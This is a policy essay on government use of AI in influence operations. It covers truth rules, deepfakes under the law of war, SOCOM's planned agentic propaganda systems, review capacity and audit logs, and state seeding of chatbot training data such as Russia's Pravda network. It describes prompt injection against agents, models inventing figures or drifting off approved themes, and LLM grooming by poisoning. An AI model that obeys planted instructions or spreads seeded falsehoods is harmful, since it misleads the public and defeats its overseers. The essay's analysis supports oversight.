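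The words "sponsor" and "encourage" make this rule broader than the American propaganda laws, because they also cover lies that an official gets others to spread for free. The words "should know" matter most for AI, because models tend to become less accurate when someone tunes or instructs them to persuade. An officer who sends out a hundred unchecked claims from such a model can't tell which ones are false, but should know that some are. Sending them would be recklessness under the declaration, even if the officer never meant to lie.

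The monitors hold governments to a stricter standard of truthfulness than citizens. They want states to abolish general bans on "false news", because the right to free expression also protects people who are wrong. A ministry with the power to punish falsehood will be tempted to use it against critics, but forbidding the ministry itself to lie threatens nobody's freedom.

The declaration does not bind any state. OSCE's *The Joint Declarations on Freedom of Expression*, a working paper on the series, says the declarations have had limited impact and visibility, although some courts have drawn on them.

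A second difficulty is that the rule makes no exception for war. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call for Russian eavesdroppers to hear. Read literally, the declaration would forbid that call. But the monitors said they were worried about disinformation that misleads "a population", so it makes more sense to apply their rule to messages for the public and leave deception between armies to the law of war.

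### What American doctrine requires

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's PSYOP manual gives planners a list of legal issues to consider, which covers authority to send the message, copyright, broadcasting regulations, agreements with host countries, and the ban on treachery in international law. Neither this list nor the manual's appendix on law contains a general requirement that messages be true. The manual does tell reviewers to check the "accuracy of persuasive arguments", but that may only mean checking that the arguments suit the audience.

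Military deception doctrine is stricter about who may be deceived. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.4*, the target of a deception is the enemy decision-maker with the authority to take the action the commander wants, and commanders must not use the information they release to the public as part of the deception. The Marine Corps's 2024 deception manual also forbids misleading the American public, Congress or the media, according to Military.com's *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024).

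These rules leave out foreign civilians. They are not enemy decision-makers, so they fall outside the remit of deception planners, but PSYOP units may send them messages without any clear duty to tell the truth. The military's posts about Chinese vaccines fell into this gap. Adding a duty to tell the truth to the PSYOP manual would not reliably close it, because the preface allows commanders to depart from the doctrine in "exceptional circumstances". The duty belongs in a statute, or at least in an order from the defence secretary.

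### Forty-two mostly accurate articles

Entorno Diario is the best test of how far a truth rule should go. The US-funded news site reached millions of Latin Americans through posts that appear to have been paid for. DiResta recovered the text of 553 of its pages, published between July 2023 and September 2025. With help from two language models, she checked the quotations, claims and headlines in 42 articles that had been amplified on X. She found one major factual error, in an article that confused Colombia's Gulf Clan with Mexico's Gulf Cartel. The 42 articles were not a random sample, so the rest of the site may have been more or less accurate, but they are a good guide to what its operators wanted people to see.

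The military-linked accounts that platforms removed in 2022 sometimes spread rumours, for example that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. A rule against false statements would forbid that rumour but allow almost everything in the 42 articles.

Many of the articles were nevertheless misleading. One linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to PowerChina, a Chinese company that was more than two years late in building a hospital in the Usme district. After she was stabbed, an ambulance had to take her to a hospital farther away. The construction delay and the longer ambulance trip are both true, but the article gave no evidence that she would have lived if the new hospital had been open.

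Another article reported that the authorities had seized coltan, a metal ore, that came from dissidents of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army. The ore was passing through intermediaries and would eventually have gone abroad, presumably to a Chinese buyer. The article was billed in its headline as shedding light on "links between FARC dissidents and China". A few other stories gave evidence of wrongdoing but didn't mention that one of the events had happened years before.

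A truth rule should cover such cases. A reviewer could apply it by writing down the conclusion readers would likely draw from the headline and layout, which for the murder story would be something like "this woman died because the Chinese company delayed". The reviewer then asks whether the unit could honestly publish that sentence on its own. It could not, so it should not lead readers to the same belief by placing two facts side by side.

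If reviewers disagree about what an article implies, they can ask readers. PSYOP units already test their products on people before use. A unit could show the murder story to one group and give another group the same two facts in separate articles. If many more people in the first group blame PowerChina for the death, the story's arrangement of the facts has produced that belief. The second group is needed because some readers may blame PowerChina only because they already disliked Chinese companies.

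This test should not apply to the choice of subject. Entorno Diario's lack of favourable stories about China is one-sided but not dishonest, provided that readers can see which government is making the case. The exception is when an article omits a fact that would overturn its conclusion. Suppose PowerChina had been late because the city took two years to hand over the land. An article that blamed the company without mentioning this would mislead readers as badly as a false date would.

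The two parts of the rule need different enforcement because judgments about what an item implies are less certain than judgments about its facts. Known falsehoods should be prohibited outright, and officials who approve one should face discipline. An independent auditor who samples published items and can order corrections would be better suited to handle misleading arrangements of true facts. If officers also faced discipline for these, awkward headlines would lead to disciplinary cases, and officers would soon stop publishing.

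### Ruses, perfidy and terror

The law of war permits many kinds of deception against enemy soldiers. *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a CSIS report by Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), summarises the rules, which come mainly from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A ruse is an act meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly. It is lawful if it breaks no other rule and does not exploit his trust in legal protection. The protocol's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

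Perfidy, the forbidden kind of deception, means making an enemy believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". The Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, gives the example of an email inviting the enemy to a meeting with a Red Cross representative that is really an ambush. If perfidy became common, soldiers would stop accepting genuine surrenders.

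Khan noted in her report to the UN that armies must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and that threats of violence meant to terrorise them are unlawful. An AI-made message may be a lawful ruse against soldiers but unlawful when civilians receive it.

The Tallinn Manual lists fake orders that seem to come from the enemy as a lawful ruse, so an army may probably clone an enemy commander's voice and order his troops to surrender. It must then take them prisoner. Shooting them as they came out would be a crime even though the order was fake. Planners may overlook that such tricks can also make a war harder to end. Wars often end when real commanders tell their troops to stop fighting, and after several fake orders the troops may not believe the real one.

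Suppose an army broadcasts an AI-made announcement that both governments have agreed to a ceasefire, then attacks the enemy soldiers who leave their trenches. This is very likely perfidy, because those soldiers relied on the army's legal duty to hold fire. If the army uses the announcement only to withdraw its own troops, the law is less clear. A ban should still cover this use, because civilians who hear the announcement may leave their shelters while the shelling continues, and because both sides will need people to believe a real ceasefire announcement later.

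*Invented phone users.* The Pentagon's proposed AI personalities for decoy phones are much easier to accept, because they are camouflage and don't give anyone a false belief about politics. Peck explains that they are meant to mask "digital exhaust", the location data and device identifiers that phones give off and that intelligence services use to find people. But if a decoy unit seems to have its headquarters in a block of flats, the enemy may bomb the flats, so commanders should keep decoys that imitate soldiers away from civilians.

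An army might fake a video of its own troops massacring villagers and send it to the next village so that people flee. This is unlawful even though the massacre never happened, because it is a threat meant to terrorise civilians. If the video instead shows the enemy doing the killing, it may not break any specific rule of war, but it could set off revenge attacks on whichever community viewers associate with the enemy.

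Some of the officials and executives whom Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian interviewed were comfortable with a deepfake of a burial pit from an atrocity if strong evidence showed that the pit existed and anyone who filmed it would be killed. Their view has some force, because killers should not benefit from having kept cameras out. But the deepfake's makers would have to invent the number of bodies, their clothes and the state of the ground. If they got any of it wrong, the killers could point to the fake and deny the real grave. A reconstruction clearly labelled throughout, like those in documentaries, would convey the same facts without this risk.

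### Proposals for a code on official deepfakes

*Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a Brookings Institution paper by Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), proposes two related ways to govern deepfakes made by democratic states. The first is an international code of conduct, perhaps under the United Nations. The second is a "Deepfakes Equities Process" inside the US government, modeled on an existing process in which agencies decide together whether to exploit a software flaw they have discovered or report it to the maker for repair.

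They would rule out using deepfakes to divide allies, undermine popular support or polarise societies. They also tell democracies not to answer an enemy's deepfake propaganda with their own, since democracies depend more on an informed public and would suffer more. They are more open to narrow military uses, such as a deepfake of a Russian general ordering troops to withdraw from a besieged Ukrainian city so that relief can enter.

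In a CSIS report of March 2024, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian turned the idea into seven questions. They wrote five scenarios and discussed them with six people, including a retired American general, a former head of a US intelligence agency and a former White House lawyer. The table uses rough judgments to answer their questions for the fake general and for one of their scenarios, in which intelligence agencies want to bring down a hostile leader after a disputed election.

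| Question | Fake general on a military radio network | Fake videos of the leader taking a payoff and laughing at dead protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work? | Perhaps for an hour, until someone checks | Doubtful, as he can blame foreigners |
| Who will see it? | A few radio operators and their officers | The whole country, then everyone else |
| Whom might it harm? | Mostly soldiers | Protesters, if he cracks down |
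| Is it lawful? | Probably, as a ruse | Disputed |
| Whom does it portray? | A general | A head of state |
| What is the goal? | To get relief to civilians | To replace a government |
| Could someone trace it? | Probably, in time | Probably, in time |

The questions separate these two cases well, but they are not ranked, so they do not settle a case in which the answers conflict. In another scenario, a ruler is planning genocide, and his intelligence chief wants Western help to overthrow him. The proposed deepfake would show the ruler boasting of theft and calling his supporters stupid. Preventing genocide is an extremely good goal, but the audience is a whole nation and the chance of success is unknown. The plan would also put the intelligence chief in power. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian suggest that it might be wiser to release true evidence of the ruler's plans, perhaps over the mobile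 phone network, because he would find it harder to refute.

The interviewees largely accepted using deepfakes in response to an enemy's deepfakes. One executive proposed a policy of "no first use", under which a government could answer an enemy's deepfake with many of its own. The Brookings paper advises against this and has the better argument, because the people who would see these deepfakes are mostly civilians who did not make the first one.

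All six opposed using deepfakes on a government's own population. All but one approved of fake technical documents that would waste a thief's time and that only the thief is likely to read.

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian propose a White House commission to ask the questions, with members from the Defense, Justice, State and Treasury departments and the intelligence agencies, plus a civil society representative with a security clearance. The president would approve each use at first, although in a war the defence secretary might do so. In *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), the same three writers explain why the civil society representative is useful. If an agency faked evidence that a dictator was persecuting a minority, Americans from that minority would be afraid for their relatives and might lobby Congress because of the false evidence.

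That is a sensible safeguard for Americans, but nobody on the commission would represent the foreigners who see the fake. There is also a way around it. The former White House lawyer thought that once a president had approved a covert action, the CIA alone would decide whether to use deepfakes. And the commission would have no say over written lies, which can do as much harm as lies in a video.

A commission should therefore decide only the cases that a firmer limit leaves open. That limit should be a red line for messages to civilians in any country. In these messages, a government should not state what it knows or should know to be false, or pass off an AI-made or altered recording as real. It should also not arrange true facts to suggest a conclusion it could not honestly state. The exception for enemy forces in combat should apply here too, for any ruse the law of war allows, but fake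 ceasefires should remain forbidden.

### Credibility, denial and escalation

The usual practical argument against governments making fakes is that exposure would destroy their credibility for years. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian think exposure is likely, because news organisations check suspicious recordings, future software may detect fakes that today's cannot, and agencies like to leak their successes. One interviewee imagined a newspaper article revealing how the US government had fooled Vladimir Putin, after which people would doubt real American evidence in the next crisis.

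Exposed fakes could plausibly damage a government's credibility, but the evidence for this is mostly expert opinion, and history gives some reason for doubt. During the Cold War, American intelligence forged letters from East Germany's trade ministry telling foreign customers that it could no longer accept orders. The ministry had to write to all its customers because it did not know who had received a forgery. The United States kept enough credibility to lead an alliance for decades afterwards. A single exposed fake may do less damage than critics predict, but frequent fakes would give people good reason to doubt any recording a government released.

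Fakes also help anyone who wants to deny something real. A leader caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is a deepfake, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend." Doubt can be dangerous even if nobody has faked anything. In Gabon, the president gave a stiff, expressionless address that critics suspected was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup. The Brookings paper points out that he may simply have been ill. A democracy that admits to making deepfakes gives people everywhere more reason to suspect that real recordings are fake, and makes its own genuine footage of a war crime less convincing.

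In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He said this would affect the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" it needs to deter an attack. He also said his own staff had played deepfake pranks on him that outsiders probably could not have recognised. Defense One's headline, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, goes further than his quoted remarks, which concern doubt and weakened deterrence. But weaker deterrence makes war more likely. If allies can't agree on whether footage of tanks near a border is real, they will respond late, and an aggressor may count on the delay.

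Bradley was talking about adversaries, but American fakes could cause the same confusion. A fake can also provoke a government directly. In 2017, several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar after hackers spread invented quotations from its emir. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian warn that a ruler who sees a fake that makes a general look disloyal might purge his officers or invade earlier than planned.

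Such mistakes are more likely when AI interprets the information. In spring 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war". Nobody had tried to deceive anyone in this case, but a deliberate fake would be meant to cause the same kind of error, and its makers could not be sure who would act on it.

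Even decoy phones, which may draw fire away from real soldiers in war, could be dangerous in a tense peace. If phones imitating a thousand soldiers appeared beside a disputed border during a crisis, the other side's software might report that an invasion force was gathering. A commander should therefore need approval from the civilian leadership to imitate a troop build-up with decoys before fighting has begun.

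## Human approval, automation and oversight

Civilian approval is a workable check on decoy troop build-ups, because a commander would plan very few of them. It is much harder to apply to software that answers thousands of people an hour. Officials who want such software promise that people will stay in charge of it, which could mean that an officer reads every message or only that a general once approved a plan.

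### What Special Operations Command asked for

In August 2025, The Intercept reported on a document listing technology that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hoped to buy. The document was probably the July amendment to SOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2025), a standing call for proposals that the command has revised several times since 2020.

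The command wanted agentic systems, which are AI models that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human instruction at each step. Several models with different roles would work together to "increase the scale of influence operations". They would collect what people were saying online, analyse it and reply in real time. The command said it needed these systems because online debate moves too fast for soldiers to keep up.

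It also wanted the system to "suppress dissenting arguments", which could mean answering an argument or burying it under replies. It requested "source material" that friendly messages could cite. This would undermine human review, because an officer who checked a reply's source might find an article that the same system had written.

The most troubling request was for the system to be able to get into the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit its messages, then use what it finds to write messages aimed at them. The limit on singling out critics would forbid this even if an officer approved every message.

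Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI ensure accountability by "requiring human oversight and decision-making". He did not say what the humans would decide. If soldiers are too slow to write the replies, they are probably also too slow to read them all. Yayboke, the chief operating officer of an AI company, is similarly vague in *Channeling Augustus*. He argues for American agentic influence operations abroad and wants humans to have "multiple points of control", but he describes only one, which is checking the sources that the agents collect.

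No contract for the system seems to be public, which is not surprising because the command wanted technology it could use within five to seven years. In December 2025 it invited companies to demonstrate agentic AI at a Florida range the following April, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks candidates for agentic AI experimentation* (2025). The uses it listed included intelligence and mission planning, but not influence. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports an agreement worth up to $7.5 million for Omega, software that drafts and repairs campaign plans for commanders. Omega does not write messages to the public. Simpler AI tools are probably in use already, since some articles on La Tilde, the US-funded site for Latin America, appear to be AI-generated.

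### Three levels of approval

Suppose the US military wants to dissuade young men in a West African country from joining a foreign mercenary company, and uses an AI system to do it. An officer could approve each message, a set of themes and limits, or only the campaign as a whole.

| What the officer approves | Example | What nobody checks before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | "Ask the company what it paid the families of last year's dead." | Little, if the officer has time to read properly |
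| Themes and limits | Discuss pay and death benefits, and avoid national politics | The facts, the wording and who is reading |
| The campaign alone | Cut recruitment by a fifth | All of these, and the choice of themes and audiences |

American practice now includes approval of both the themes in a programme and the messages. According to the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025), the regional commander delegates approval of each series of messages "to the lowest practical level". An AI agent that wrote its own replies would remove that lower-level approval.

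The number of reviewers needed to keep it is

messages an hour × minutes per review ÷ 60.

Three minutes per review leaves little time to check claims. In the experiment against elite debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, which take over a minute to read. The table uses invented volumes and assumes that staffing one position 24 hours a day, seven days a week, takes five people.

| Messages an hour | Reviewers on duty | Total staff | Time per message with only ten on duty |
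|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 30 minutes |
| 600 | 30 | 150 | 1 minute |
| 6,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 6 seconds |

A reviewer who spends six seconds on a message is only clicking a button. Ten reviewers who spent three minutes on each message would clear 200 an hour. If 600 arrived each hour, 3,200 would be waiting after an eight-hour shift, and the last of them would go out the next day.

The Pentagon could not easily find the extra staff. DoD OIG found in 2024 that the Army had not recruited, trained or kept enough people for PSYOP. In September 2026 the Army also inactivated one of its four PSYOP groups (Ioanes, 2026, *US Army’s 8th Psychological Operations Group inactivated*), although this was part of a reorganisation and may not mean fewer soldiers.

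A second AI model could screen the messages and send only suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 2% of 6,000 messages an hour break a rule, and the screening model catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers would see about 400 messages an hour, which 20 people could handle. But 12 rule-breaking messages would still go out every hour, or 288 a day. The true number might be higher, because two models trained on similar data may make the same factual errors.

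### What broader approval leaves unchecked

When an officer approves the themes an AI system may discuss, that does not ensure its statements are true. If a recruit's brother asks how many of the company's men died last year and the model doesn't know, it may invent a figure, say 312, that nobody has approved. Giving the model a list of verified facts and telling it to say when it doesn't know would help, although models do not always follow such instructions.

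Conversations can also drift from the approved theme. Suppose a man replies that his president is worse than the mercenaries. The model defends the president to keep the conversation going, and a few replies later it is urging the man to vote for the president's party. Each reply follows from the one before, so a filter that checks replies separately may find no clear breach.

If a system learns from which replies work, its behaviour could drift over a campaign. The special operations command's December 2025 request stated that learning during use is not allowed in some cases, such as firing weapons, because it "may lead to undesired behavior". The command should apply the same precaution to messages and retest a system before any update goes live.

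The reply may also reach someone outside the approved audience. The model has little information about the person asking about death benefits beyond what they have typed, so it could be answering a fifteen-year-old, or an American in Minneapolis with cousins in the country. Opponents can also manipulate the system. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that researchers have shown how easily outsiders can divert agentic AI. For example, a mercenary recruiter might hide instructions in a post to get the American system to praise the recruiter's company.

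Human approval of the campaign alone should never be enough, because the system then chooses its own methods and might choose to frighten recruits' mothers.

Human approval does not guarantee that an influence campaign is acceptable either. People wrote the posts against Chinese vaccines, and commanders went ahead with the campaign after diplomats objected. An approving officer needs rules on truth, sponsorship and audience, and needs to be able to refuse.

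The limit on automation should therefore depend on who started the exchange. An officer should read every post, advertisement or reply before a government sends it to people who did not ask for it. An AI system may answer people who choose to talk to it if it tells them at the start that it is an AI and which agency runs it. A named officer must also have approved its themes and limits after tests in the audience's language. Under this rule, the system the command wants could reply to strangers' posts only as fast as officers could read its drafts.

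A duty officer working from approved themes could clear an urgent post quickly. Practitioners will still object that human approval is too slow. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, online stories become accepted as fact within minutes, while the department takes weeks to decide anything. But a three-minute review does not cause that delay, and one post seen by 100,000 people probably has more effect than a thousand replies each seen by one person.

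### Rehearsing campaigns on simulated societies

The special operations command also wants to test campaigns before running them, using "agent‐based replicas of individuals and groups" and eventually models of entire societies. In a simple version, planners would give a language model the profile of a typical person, such as a 22-year-old fisherman with two children, and ask how he would respond to a message. They would repeat this for thousands of profiles and compare the responses to different drafts.

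Such a rehearsal could catch an insulting phrase before any real person reads it. Yayboke hopes that simulating thousands of outcomes will also help operators reduce the risk to civilians. Both are good uses, but Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, warned The Intercept that officers trying to understand a "complex and understudied country" may rely on an AI that produces the answers they want to hear. Models often contain the least information about the countries where planners most need help.

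Picking the highest-scoring of many drafts makes such errors worse. If planners test a thousand drafts in a simulation, the top score is probably too high. The draft that earned it may also be manipulative or, like the replies selected for persuasiveness in the British experiments, less accurate.

Planners can check a simulation by comparing its predictions with results from tests on real people, provided those results were not used to build it. A bad simulated result should be enough to stop a message, but a good one should never replace an officer's approval, even if the simulation has done well in these checks. A government should also not build replicas of named private people, because the main use for a replica of a journalist, for example, would be finding out what might silence him.

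### Who authorises and who is told

Section 397 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, requires the defence secretary to give one Senate-confirmed official oversight of all the department's information operations. This adviser must set standards for when an operation names its sponsor and supervise a process for reducing the risk that Americans see material meant only for foreigners. The adviser also supervises the conduct of the operations and so has a stake in their success, which makes the adviser a poor choice to investigate whether anyone broke the rules.

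A 2019 provision, printed with section 397, largely determines how far the military can run anonymous campaigns on its own authority. Congress declared that clandestine military operations in the "information environment", including influence operations in places where there is no fighting, count as traditional military activities. They therefore need no presidential finding.

In exchange, Congress requires the secretary to brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones, and on the legal issues they raise. Section 398 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has also required written notices since December 2022. Within 48 hours after a combatant command starts a new PSYOP plan or changes the scope of an existing one, the secretary must tell the committees the plan's objectives, target audience,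 methods, cost and expected duration. Congress also receives an annual report.

Section 398 also bans the Pentagon from funding clandestine psychological operations designed to influence American opinion, politics, policies or media. The ban applies even to traditional military activities, which the covert-action statute exempts. But like that statute, it depends on intent, so it does not stop operations aimed at foreign audiences from also reaching Americans.

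Congress did not write these laws with agentic systems in mind. At 6,000 messages an hour, a system could send 288,000 in the 48 hours before the first notice was due. It is unclear whether handing an existing campaign over to AI counts as a change in scope, since the audience and objectives might stay the same. Africa Command's main PSYOP programme dates from September 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and was still the framework for its work in 2024. Congress should state that automating replies is a change in scope and require notice before the automation starts.

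Legal review has a similar gap. A lawyer can examine a programme, a series or a model's instructions, but not replies that the model has yet to write. Neither section requires a lawyer to review a sample of those replies once they are written.

### Where secrecy defeats oversight

A notice to Congress describes the plan for an operation but doesn't include its messages. The military could have accurately described the vaccine campaign as countering Chinese influence in the Philippines, and few members would have questioned that. Quarterly briefings to Congress were already required when the campaign began, but complaints from Facebook, not from Congress, led the White House to order an end to it. Members who object to a classified operation can't tell voters why.

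Recipients can't complain about a message if they don't know who sent it. Section 398 doesn't help them. It requires the secretary to inform Congress promptly when someone leaks a clandestine operation, but not when an operation spreads a falsehood.

DoD OIG's review of Africa Command found that the command had planned, conducted and measured three PSYOP series from 2024 as policy required. The public can learn little else from the review, because the published version redacts the other findings and the recommendations. Compliance is also weak evidence of honesty, because the PSYOP manual the inspectors used contains no general rule that messages be true. The inspectors listed visits and interviews only with American officials, so they apparently did not interview anyone in the audience.

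The Pentagon's assistant secretary for special operations reviews PSYOP plans and their effectiveness. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) found that the assistant secretary's office cannot effectively oversee the special operations command's purchases, partly because department policy has not fully enabled it to. This would make it hard for the office to supervise the purchase of an agentic influence system.

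### What the proposed remedies would have caught

American forces must already record their PSYOP activities in a shared database, from the plan down to the series. With an agentic system, one series could contain a million replies. A complete log would keep every reply, the post it answered, the model's instructions and the name of the officer responsible. The text of 6,000 replies an hour, at 300 words each, comes to roughly 100 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

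Such a log would have shown whether soldiers or contractors wrote the Philippine vaccine posts. Separate software should keep the log so that neither a contractor nor a hijacked agent can alter it. Because the log would also contain the private political views of many foreigners, the law should bar intelligence agencies from searching it.

Independent reviewers cannot read a million replies after they are sent, but they can find common faults by checking a random sample. If 1% of replies contain a falsehood, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 15 minutes per reply, two people could check the sample in about a week. They would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies, so they should also investigate complaints and search the replies for dangerous subjects such as medicine.

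An outside reviewer would have spotted the vaccine posts in the first sample, because the problem was in the messages themselves. The Pentagon's own reviews, including the wider one in 2022, began only after the posts had ended. In 2019 Congress told the secretary to designate an organisationally independent body to measure the impact of information operations. That body could also review the messages if Congress told it to check their accuracy.

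A stopping rule sets out in advance the conditions for halting a campaign, such as too many falsehoods in a sample or too many American readers. A rule that suspended accounts after a credible outside warning could have ended the deceptive COVID posts about a year earlier, when Facebook first complained. Someone outside the unit would need the power to suspend the accounts, since even a White House order did not stop the posts promptly.

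Automation makes halting a campaign easier in one respect, since a single system is simpler to turn off than hundreds of accounts run by contractors. A messaging system should stop sending when it loses contact with headquarters, whereas Omega can keep planning. Opponents might file false complaints to trigger a halt, but the campaign loses little if a reviewer has to decide within a day.

**A duty to correct falsehoods.** With a complete log of who received each message, a government could send corrections to the people who received false ones, which was impossible with leaflets. The Pentagon's private admission to Manila came almost three years after the vaccine posts ended and did not help anyone who had read them. A prompt correction might have reached some readers before vaccines were widely available, though it could not have helped those who had already acted on the posts. It would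 also have revealed the sponsor, so a government that accepts this duty can't keep its campaigns secret for long.

A government could publish all its messages to civilians after a fixed delay, perhaps one year, with the names of local writers removed. Under this rule, the officers who approved the vaccine posts would have known that Filipinos and Americans would later read them under the Pentagon's name, and some might have refused, although publication would have come too late to stop any posts they did approve. Publication would also reveal slant that is visible only across many messages, as in Entorno Diario's coverage of China.

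The public release date for oversight reviews should be set automatically. The Defense Department's inspector general finished the Africa Command review in July 2025, but the public got a heavily redacted copy only in February 2026, through the freedom-of-information office. The inspector general's web page for the review now links to a redacted version but still has a notice that none is available.

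## Influence over what chatbots say

A government can influence a chatbot's answers without sending the user any messages. When someone asks a company's model a question, the answer may favour the government for reasons the user can't see. A complete log of the government's messages would not record this influence.

Suppose workers died while a government was building a dam, and a student later asks a chatbot whether the work was safe. The government could have influenced the answer in four ways.

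| Route | What the government does | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the media | Keeps the deaths out of the newspapers, so models have little to learn from | Anyone who compares local and foreign reports |
| Planted material | Publishes fifty supposedly independent articles saying nobody died, for models and their search tools to find | Researchers who trace the sites |
| Orders to developers | Tells a company that its chatbot must not mention the deaths | Only the company, unless the order is public |
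| Conditions of purchase | Buys a model for schools on condition that it praises the dam | Anyone who can read the contract |

### What models learn from a controlled press

Models learn from huge collections of web text. State media usually let anyone copy their articles, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China, on whether this difference affects models' answers.

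They began with 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They searched these for long stretches of text that also appeared in newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or in articles on an official study app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the state's wording in the training data.

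AI companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state material. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model, extra training on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the retrained model called it a democratic country. Unscripted state-controlled news from the same period had a weaker effect. This experiment is the best evidence that state text causes the slant, but it probably exaggerates the effect, because the documents a model was trained on most recently influence it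 more.

Commercial models showed a similar slant. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time, as they would by chance.

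The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' politics, both in English and in each country's main language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the pattern held when they repeated the test on current models for 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

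A correlation between countries can't prove the cause, since countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The gap between two languages also doesn't show which answer is more accurate, because English-language writing might be too harsh on some governments. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared against Chinese or Spanish instead of English. Together with the Llama experiment, the results are good evidence that press control changes what chatbots tell people, but they don't support an exact estimate of how much.

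Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments had deliberately influenced chatbots this way. Censors were trying to control what their own citizens read. Now that the side effect on chatbots is public knowledge, governments have a reason to pursue it.

### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of more than 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots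 run on.

The network's purpose is inferred from its behaviour, but leaked documents show that another Russian organisation planned to influence chatbots. The Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions, planned imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly for this purpose. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, adds that at least three of the imitation Wikipedias went online before their hosting company blocked them. The plans are good evidence of what the contractor intended, but they are poor evidence that it succeeded because such plans are partly sales pitches.

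Estimates of the network's success vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, four of them to support a falsehood.

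The citations came almost entirely from prompts about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in coverage "data voids" and argue that the gaps explain the citations better than successful grooming does. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own test was small, used only English and ran on a single day in April 2025.

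Newer models can still do badly in these gaps. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI, which campaigns against disinformation, chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so the overall risk could still be low. If one question in a thousand fell into such a gap, a 70% failure rate would affect seven answers in every 10,000.

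However, a government can create a gap in news coverage by inventing a story. If it makes up a scandal about a little-known mayor, no newspaper will have written about it, and a voter who asks a chatbot about the mayor may get an answer based only on the planted pages. Seeding is therefore probably a weak way to change world opinion about a war, but it could do real damage to a small target.

The largest test suggests that openly state-run outlets matter more than the Pravda network. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They concluded that the main cause was how the assistants choose sources, not coordinated interference. They work for a NATO-accredited centre that has an interest in the subject, but the centre would also have had good reason to report a Russian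 plot if it had found one.

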